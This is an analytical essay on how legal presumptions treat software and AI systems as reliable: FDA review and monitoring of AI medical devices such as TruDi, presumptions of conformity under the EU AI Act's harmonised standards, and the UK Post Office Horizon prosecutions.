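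Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to the Reuters investigation. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

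Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, are suing in Texas. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's present owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence connects the AI with any injury.

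The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but Reuters gives no figure for the number of operations. If surgeons' use of TruDi also rose ninefold, the risk in each operation stayed the same. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity about a new feature may make people more likely to file one. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so the courts will also have to separate any error by the system from any error by its user.

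Makers must report deaths and serious injuries even if they blame the user, so a report is not an admission of fault. They also investigate the incidents themselves. KFF Health News reviewed more than 4,500 reports on Thoratec's heart pumps, which do not involve AI, and reported that the company had found no problem with the device or its use in nearly 90 per cent of them. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that they had done so in one case. Outsiders have little means of checking such conclusions. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of those reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

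In the TruDi reports, surgeons and others have repeatedly described the same kind of failure, which is a good reason to investigate. The reports might make a patient's claim plausible enough for disclosure under the EU directive. To show that the AI caused an injury, an expert would need the records of that operation, and could then run them through the software versions from before and after the change. If only the newer version misplaced the instrument, that would be strong evidence. A court's protective order covers some of the records in the Texas cases, so the public can't make this comparison.

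### Drift, patients and hospitals

An AI device can also become less accurate without anyone altering it, which is called performance drift. Chambers noted in August 2026 that the FDA had so far authorised only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after release. But a locked model can still drift if a hospital replaces its scanners or starts to treat different patients.

Even when a model's basic accuracy stays the same, the share of its alarms that are right depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of lung cancers on X-rays and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so about 69 per cent of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 10 of every 1,000 people have cancer, it raises 9 correct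 alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8 per cent are right. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the clinic would trust them far too much in the screening programme.

Makers often publish too little to show which patients a device suits. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only one of those studies gave results by sex, and two gave them by age.

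A finding that a new device is equivalent to an older one would not show whether the new device will keep performing well after release. Two programs can perform equally well on the data the maker submits before release, and both can do worse in a different hospital or on next year's scanner. The older device may not even contain AI.

Users can't be relied on to notice either. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of such software from 510(k) review if, among other conditions, the maker had an earlier clearance and a plan for monitoring the software after release. The company said radiologists would readily detect any change that affected safety. The FDA disagreed and refused the petition on 1 April 2026 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). For example, when a program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the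 doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether the program is right.

Under the petition, one clearance would have been the basic fact from which the FDA presumed that a maker's later products were acceptable. The agency's experience counted against this. Over several years, it had put on hold every application for one type of detection software, partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results, although many of the applicants already had an authorised product. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had also objected that the exemption would allow entirely new products, including some with novel designs, onto the market without review.

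### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

The FDA suggested that makers use a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a maker intends to make to an AI device and how it will assess each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those updates without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Makers can use these plans on all three routes to market. The FDA cleared SubtleHD-PET, a program that processes medical images, with a plan in May 2026 after a 150-day review (510k Database, *K254013 SubtleHD-PET (1.x)*).

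Suppose the maker of the lung cancer program has a plan that lets it retrain the model on new X-rays, provided that each new version still finds 90 per cent of the cancers in a fixed test set. The FDA reviews version 1.0. Two years later a patient's hospital is using version 1.4, which misses her tumour. The FDA has examined the test that this version had to pass, but not the version itself.

If a device is cleared without a plan, its maker can point to a review of the program or of a version close to it. A plan lets the maker point instead to a review of the procedure for making new versions, so somebody has to establish that the maker followed that procedure. If version 1.4 found only 86 per cent of the cancers in the test set and the maker released it anyway, the plan does not cover that version. The maker holds the test records, so it would make sense for any presumption in its favour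 to depend on producing them.

The plans help patients because a maker can correct a known weakness without waiting months for a decision. They help less with drift. For example, version 1.4 could pass a test on X-rays from 2024 and still perform poorly on the hospital's new scanner. A plan can allow retraining to fix this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

### FDA policy in 2026

Chambers explains that the FDA has no laws or regulations specific to AI and applies its ordinary device rules. After a device is released, most of its maker's duties are triggered by specific events. The maker must investigate complaints, report serious incidents within 30 days and check the device again after a design change. Drift may not trigger any of these duties until it has harmed someone, and perhaps not even then if doctors attribute a missed tumour to bad luck.

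The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025 and has not finalised it. An earlier FDA priority list put this guidance in the second tier. On 1 October 2026, the agency included it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even if finalised, the guidance would not bind makers, since FDA guidance creates no enforceable duties.

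The most relevant ideas are in the FDA's (2026) discussion paper of 18 August on medical devices that use generative AI. They include repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs and watching for declining performance. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is sceptical because the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz adds that the monitoring may require new legal powers, which the discussion paper does not address.

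It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the general-purpose model underneath a device as well as the maker's own model, and another company may control the general-purpose one. Hospitals see the patients, but the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA not to make monitoring too burdensome and has pointed to disparities between hospitals, 24x7 reports. The FDA lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist unit in early 2025, according to Reuters. Their work included checking whether a model's performance deteriorated over time. The government says that the FDA is still recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices. By November 2026 the paper had drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

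Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which a clearance would expire after a limited time unless the maker supplied data confirming that the device worked. At present, nothing happens to a device until the FDA or the maker discovers a problem.

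## The EU AI Act: what following a harmonised standard proves

The EU has no agency like the FDA that reviews AI systems before they go on sale. Under the EU AI Act, most providers (the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name) assess their own high-risk systems. If a provider chooses to follow a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the European Commission requested to support an EU law), authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act began to confer this presumption in October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider can follow it and still sell a bad AI system.

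An AI system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, marking exams or policing. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift.

### From request to presumption

Since 1985 the EU has kept technical detail out of most of its product laws. Legislators write short "essential requirements" and leave the rest to standards. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, but gives no figure.

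The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent one for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. The Commission's FAQ on the subject lists ten areas the standards must cover: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

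JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote. European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but neither draft nor vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

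When CEN and CENELEC deliver a finished standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and with its own request. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only this publication creates the presumption, which Article 40(1) limits to the requirements that the standard covers (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*). A provider can also prove compliance without following a standard.

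The first AI standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274 on 14 October. A provider that followed EN 18286 in September therefore got no presumption from it.

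### A standard for the company

EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to design, test, document and maintain its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity with the Act, especially Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have such procedures.

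Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants from their CVs. An auditor could check whether the company tests each version before release, keeps the results and investigates complaints, as Article 17 requires. The company might do all this and still sell a program that ranks good candidates near the bottom, perhaps because its tests miss the fault. EN 18286 supports a presumption of only one of the four facts that people call "safety", which is conformity with a set of legal duties. Those duties resemble reasonable care, but meeting them is very different from selling a program without defects.

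A standard's presumption extends only as far as its annex, usually called Annex ZA, matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. If the annex matches a clause only to the Article 17 duty to monitor products after sale, following that clause supports no presumption about accuracy under Article 15. The annex also can't extend the presumption beyond what the Act grants, and it is not obvious that the Act grants one for EN 18286.

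For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) creates a presumption of conformity with "the requirements set out in Section 2". Section 2 contains Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. The European Commission's own 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The presumption also applies to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 describes an organisation. Under the checklist that the Commission uses to assess standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources, and a quality management standard can hardly meet that criterion.

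There are good arguments that the presumption also covers Article 17. The same request included a standard on Article 17, which would be odd if citing that standard had no effect. A provider that assesses its own system also has to verify its quality management system, so complying with Article 17 is part of proving that the product conforms. The strongest evidence is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July and added a paragraph to Article 40(2) about standards for "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3. The legislature evidently thought that the presumption could cover Section 3, but it did not change Article 40(1), the provision that creates the presumption.

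A court would probably accept the presumption, since both the Commission and the legislature have acted as if it exists. Until one does, a provider accused of breaching Article 17 would be unwise to rely on the citation alone. It should keep records showing that its procedures worked, which it would need anyway if an authority tried to rebut the presumption.

Companies can't use a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a substitute for following a harmonised standard. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 because its aim and concept of risk differ from the Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

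### The PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certified quality management system and sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. EU law required an outside assessor, called a notified body, to approve the quality system and the design. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the auditors. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

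A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the maker's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that the devices might not comply. PIP's records could have shown that it bought too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. The Court left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation from a notified body.

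PIP's fraud shows what an auditor of procedures can miss, though one fraud doesn't show that quality certificates are generally worthless. TÜV Rheinland assessed the manufacturing process that PIP had documented, but PIP used a different one. An AI provider could deceive an auditor similarly, for instance by presenting the test results of one model and deploying another. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for higher-risk medical devices. The AI Act requires periodic audits where a notified body is involved, and lets the body run extra tests of the AI system, but it doesn't require unannounced audits. It also doesn't require a notified body for most uses on the Annex III list.

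### How an authority can answer the presumption

In a hypothetical 2029, the Commission has cited standards in all ten areas and the Lisbon company follows every one. That year Portugal renames a nursing qualification, and the company's program starts to rank nurses who hold the old certificate, most of them over 40, below younger nurses with the same training. One of the older nurses complains to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market.

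If an authority gives reasons for asking, a provider must normally show that its system complies. The presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the authority, according to the Commission's FAQ. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence the authority then needs, but Article 74 entitles market surveillance authorities to the provider's documentation and its training and test data, and to the source code if those are not enough. The patient in the insulin case would need a court order to see any of this.

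The presumption doesn't protect the company equally against everything that the authority might find.

| What the authority finds | Effect on the presumption | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't follow the standard | It never arose | Order correction under Article 79 |
| The standard doesn't cover the requirement in question | It doesn't extend to that requirement | Order correction under Article 79 |
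| The program follows the standard but breaches a requirement that the standard covers | The authority has rebutted it | Order correction under Article 79 and report the flaw in the standard |
| The program meets every requirement and is still a risk | It stands but doesn't help the company | Order measures under Article 82 |

When an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system against the whole Act. If it finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, and say whether the breach results from a shortcoming in a harmonised standard.

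A shortcoming in the standard affects every company that relies on it, so the EU has a separate procedure for challenging the standard itself. A member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection that a standard does not entirely satisfy the law it supports. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Only public bodies can start this procedure, so neither the nurse nor a charity acting for her can use it. She can still comment on drafts and complain to an authority.

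In her case the authority may find no breach. The company tested the program properly on the qualifications that existed at the time, and the problem appeared only when Portugal changed a name. Article 82 covers this situation. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must consult the national body that protects the right concerned and then require the company to remove the risk. The authority doesn't have to prove fault. Nor does it have to show that the standard is inadequate, as the Supreme Court of Texas required Sarah Milburn to do. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

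Article 82 makes the European presumption much less dangerous than Michigan's old drug immunity, because compliance never prevents a regulator from acting on new evidence. But that evidence may never reach the regulator. The nurse knows only that she didn't get an interview, and a hospital that never meets the nurses at the bottom of the list has little reason to suspect the program. Article 82 also depends on having authorities with staff and technical knowledge, and the 2026 regulation lists delays in setting them up among its reasons for postponing the rules. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office is now the sole authority for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both.

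The presumption has no expiry date, but for EN 18286 it lasts only while the provider follows the standard, which covers maintaining a quality management system as well as setting one up. A provider that stops investigating complaints no longer follows it. A presumption based on a past approval has no such condition, nor would one based on a standard that only specified tests before release. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. The FDA's change control plans work in much the same way.

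### Crushed rock in Dublin

The presumption of conformity applies between providers and regulators. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether it also binds a court deciding a private claim.

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder repaired the centre and sued its supplier under Irish sales law, which required goods to be of merchantable quality. Under the EU's law on construction products, a product that followed the harmonised standard for such materials was presumed fit for use.

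The Court held that this presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality. Its purpose was to let construction products move freely between EU countries, not to determine a buyer's rights against a seller. By the same reasoning, a provider that followed every AI standard could still lose a claim for compensation. Following the standards would, however, make it harder for the claimant to prove a breach of a safety requirement and so obtain the Product Liability Directive's presumption of defect.

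The ruling is better known for holding that a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. This gave the Court jurisdiction to interpret the standard. The Court also emphasised that the Commission monitors the drafting and checks the result. The Commission accepts that role, but told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the content matches the law.

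### Doing without an outside assessor

Under Article 43, a harmonised standard also affects whether anyone outside the company examines certain types of system before they go on sale.

Providers of most Annex III systems, including the Lisbon company, assess themselves whether or not they follow standards. The exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body.

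Products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in their own safety law. A toy maker, for example, may assess its own toys if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), a maker that wants to use such an option for a product with high-risk AI must also apply AI standards, or the Commission's substitute, that cover every requirement in Section 2. EN 18286 doesn't meet this condition because it covers Article 17, which is outside Section 2. The EU also clarified in the 2026 regulation that adding a high-risk AI component to a product doesn't by itself oblige the maker to use an outside assessor.

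In these cases, following the standards replaces an outside assessment. The provider declares that it has followed them, the authority presumes that the system complies, and the first independent examination may come only after someone complains. An outside assessor would not catch everything, as PIP showed, but it would examine the system before the public used it. This arrangement is reasonable when a standard contains tests that anyone can repeat with the same result. It is harder to defend when compliance depends largely on the provider's own judgement, because the provider is then in effect certifying that judgement itself.

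### Nine areas without a standard

EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, a main reason was that the standards were late. Article 40 has applied since August 2026, so a provider that follows EN 18286 today is presumed to meet an obligation that does not yet apply.

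The postponement also enlarges the group of systems that may never need the presumption. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The Lisbon company could release its program in November 2027 and still be exempt from these requirements in 2029, when the nurses start to disappear from the shortlists. Software rarely goes long without changes, but the Act leaves open how much retraining counts as a significant change.

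Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that bring the same presumption as a harmonised standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, deliver late, ignore its terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is already cited or expected soon. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, rather than only losing the presumption as it would with a standard.

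In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use its power to adopt common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. It preferred to support JTC 21 and was considering issuing guidance to cover the delay. Guidance would tell providers what the Commission expects of them but would not create a presumption.

The 2026 regulation emphasises that a high-risk AI system meeting the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. "Deemed" sounds conclusive, unlike "presumed", and on this wording an authority couldn't argue that a system met the conditions but still breached Article 15. But one of the conditions is that the system actually fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. Proof of a serious security flaw would usually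 show that the system didn't meet this condition, so the provider would gain less than the wording suggests.

### Why the code of practice has less effect

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. They can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 with contributions from AI companies and others, and the Commission has endorsed it.

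A developer may rely on the code to show that it complies. But the recitals of the 2026 regulation state that the Act's codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer did too little testing of a model for dangerous capabilities. If the developer had followed a cited standard on such tests, the Office would have to presume that the developer complied and prove otherwise. If the developer had followed the code instead, it could offer this as evidence, and the Office could weigh it against everything else it knows. A developer that follows neither must show that it complies by other adequate means.

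The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to give such a code EU-wide validity through a formal act. The legislature thought formal approval unnecessary because a code brings no presumption. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

Article 40 would allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and these would carry a full presumption, but the standards now in preparation deal with high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable models therefore have the weaker form of protection, which has some advantages for the public. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request and the first citation, and a test for dangerous capabilities could easily become useless in that time. The AI Office could give such a test less weight if it were in the code, but if it were in a cited standard, the Office would have to rebut the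 presumption in each case or wait for the Commission to withdraw the citation.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the group argued that large technology companies dominate the committee, that nobody publishes its members' names and interests, and that its minutes are secret. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

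*James Elliott* strengthens the objection. If a standard becomes part of EU law once it is cited, a committee of unnamed experts has drafted law. Because such standards are part of EU law, the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) that the Commission had to release four of them, mainly on toy safety, to two non-profit organisations. The Commission had refused, to protect the copyright of the standards bodies that normally sell them, but the Court held that the public interest in free access to the law was more important.

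The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. In its view, a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the right of access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. That follows from the Court's reasoning, which rested on the standards' legal effects. But it means outsiders get free access to the text only once it is too late to change it, except for what they manage to see during the public enquiry.

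The Commission responded to concerns about industry's dominance by saying that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical experts, many of whom work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. Other groups take part in the committee's work too. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management, and that the consumer organisation ANEC took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps fund this participation. Its operating grants to ANEC average €1.37 million a year and support ANEC's work on all kinds of standards.

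The Commission also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence. The Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics, and the committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, so outsiders can't check the answers. An "independent" could be a consultant with a technology company as a client. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to work on a draft full-time, while a charity may have one person covering several committees. The Commission's own evaluation of the standards system found that such groups struggle to contribute because the process is long and expensive.

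Engineers have the expertise to test whether the Lisbon program rejects older nurses more often than equally qualified younger ones, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference the law should tolerate. If JTC 21 writes a figure into a standard, it makes that decision for the whole EU, which is acceptable only if people can find out who made the decision and whom they worked for. If it leaves the figure to each provider, authorities will have to presume conformity from a limit that the provider chose for itself. The Commission's checklist is supposed to prevent this by requiring standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

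The need for expertise doesn't explain the secrecy. Under the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. This may help engineers speak freely, but a published list of members and their employers would not reveal who argued for what.

The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked in April to meet Commission staff to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies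 for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, and nine of the ten areas still have no cited standard to which it could apply them.

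## The Post Office Horizon cases: a presumption few could rebut

Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Most were subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches. Horizon showed shortfalls at their branches, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The law required very little evidence to rebut this presumption, but hardly any subpostmaster could get that evidence.

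### Section 69 and its repeal

English law had previously put the burden on the party using a computer-produced document as evidence. Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* required that party to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use had made the document wrong.

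This was often easy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. But section 69 also encouraged challenges over irrelevant faults. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Sharon McKeown* (1997), the Lords held that a slow clock in a breath-test machine didn't undermine drink-driving convictions, because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

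Later that year the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal. The Law Gazette quotes its view that section 69 "serves no useful purpose". The Commission argued that most computer errors are either obvious or come from people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did little to prevent. It also thought that many systems had become too complex for anyone to certify. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000.

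Courts then fell back on an old common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" (quoted in BCS's *Law relating to computer generated evidence*, 2024). They had applied it to traffic lights, for example. To trigger it, a party only has to show that a computer produced the record, even if nobody has tested or approved the software.

Software is not much like a traffic light, because it can process millions of transactions correctly and still fail on one unusual combination of events. The question of whether it was "working" may therefore have no useful answer. Ladkin and colleagues argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. Christie, in *The Law Commission and section 69*, argues that the Commission misunderstood or misrepresented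 its sources. Two of the three main experts the Commission cited have confirmed that it misrepresented them.

### A light burden in law

According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, which repealed section 69, a party relying on a computer must prove that it was working if there is evidence that it may not have been. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, as the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026).

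The presumption therefore shifts only the burden of production, as in Thayer's account. But a subpostmaster, unlike a technology company, had no engineers to call as witnesses, so even this weak presumption was very hard to rebut. As a result, according to *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023), a court would accept a shortfall recorded by Horizon as real unless the defendant could show that the computer was at fault.

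### What a subpostmaster needed

One bug in Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran, came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. When a clerk tried to record a delivery of cash, the screen could freeze, and each further press of the enter key silently recorded the delivery again. The branch's accounts were wrong by £24,000. Suppose this happened to a subpostmaster who didn't know about the bug, and the Post Office accused her of theft. The table shows what she would have needed to prove her case.

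| What she had to show | Evidence she needed | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Which entry was wrong | The branch's full transaction data | Fujitsu, from which the Post Office could order it |
| That Horizon had a fault that could cause this | Fujitsu's Known Error Log and its engineers' incident reports | Fujitsu |
| That other branches had the same problem | Records of calls to the helpline | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
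| That nobody had changed her accounts remotely | Records of Fujitsu's access to branch accounts | Fujitsu |
| What these records meant | An expert with access to the system | She could hire one, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled access |

A subpostmaster who disputed Horizon's figures could print some recent reports at her branch, but these repeated the same figures. To ask for the error log, she first had to know that it existed. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems.

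Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, got further than most in challenging Horizon. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more disclosure, and her computing expert suggested ways Horizon might have failed but lacked the records to show that it had. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. The jury convicted her in October 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

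That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. A note of their meeting listed several concerns, including a possible effect on court cases about Horizon. Misra was not convicted on the presumption alone, because she had challenged the software and the prosecution had called a witness to defend it. But without the internal records, her lawyers had little to test the witness's testimony against.

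Many other defendants never went to trial because they pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Their lawyers had to consider how a jury would react to a computer record that the defence couldn't explain. A subpostmaster had to sign off the branch's accounts to keep trading, and signing a figure she knew to be wrong could amount to false accounting.

### The litigation and the 2024 Act

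It took 555 people suing together to prove that Horizon was unreliable. In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was better but still had many bugs. He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff, despite the Post Office's long-standing denials, could change those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

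The Post Office settled the claimants' case for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on their legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon. A single defendant facing a theft charge could not have paid for litigation on that scale.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (April 2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It upheld the other three because it decided that Horizon evidence had not been essential to those prosecutions. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon or disclose them to defendants. The Post Office had treated each shortfall as a proven loss, in effect leaving the accused to prove that no loss had occurred.

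Appeals were slow, and many people distrusted the courts too much to bring one. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own act. The UK act covers alleged offences such as theft and false accounting between 1996 and 2018, if the person worked in a branch that used Horizon and the alleged offence related to that work. It excludes cases the Court of Appeal had already decided.

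The 2024 Act works much like a conclusive presumption in favour of the convicted. If a case meets the conditions, the Act quashes the conviction regardless of any evidence of guilt. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people, and asked those claiming compensation to sign a statement that they were innocent.

The act doesn't cover the convictions of subpostmasters prosecuted by the government's benefits department. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts their number at about 100. The department's reviews of these prosecutions were running late in July 2026. The act also doesn't cover cases involving Capture, an earlier accounting program used in some branches. The first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

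### The case for keeping the presumption

Levitt has accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), but she argues for keeping it on practical grounds. About 90 per cent of criminal prosecutions rely on some kind of computer evidence, and most of it is uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or hospital notes. If the prosecution had to prove every device reliable, defence lawyers would insist on it, as Levitt, a former defence lawyer, said she would have done. In a rape case that relied on social media messages, the prosecution might need a statement from an American company that British police can't compel to give one, and some cases might collapse as a result.

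This is a strong objection to bringing back section 69 for every text message, but a weaker defence of presuming that accounting software is right when a conviction depends on it. Prosecutors choose records that show something wrong, so the records that reach court are not a random sample. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and a bug creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 12, half of the large shortfalls are false.

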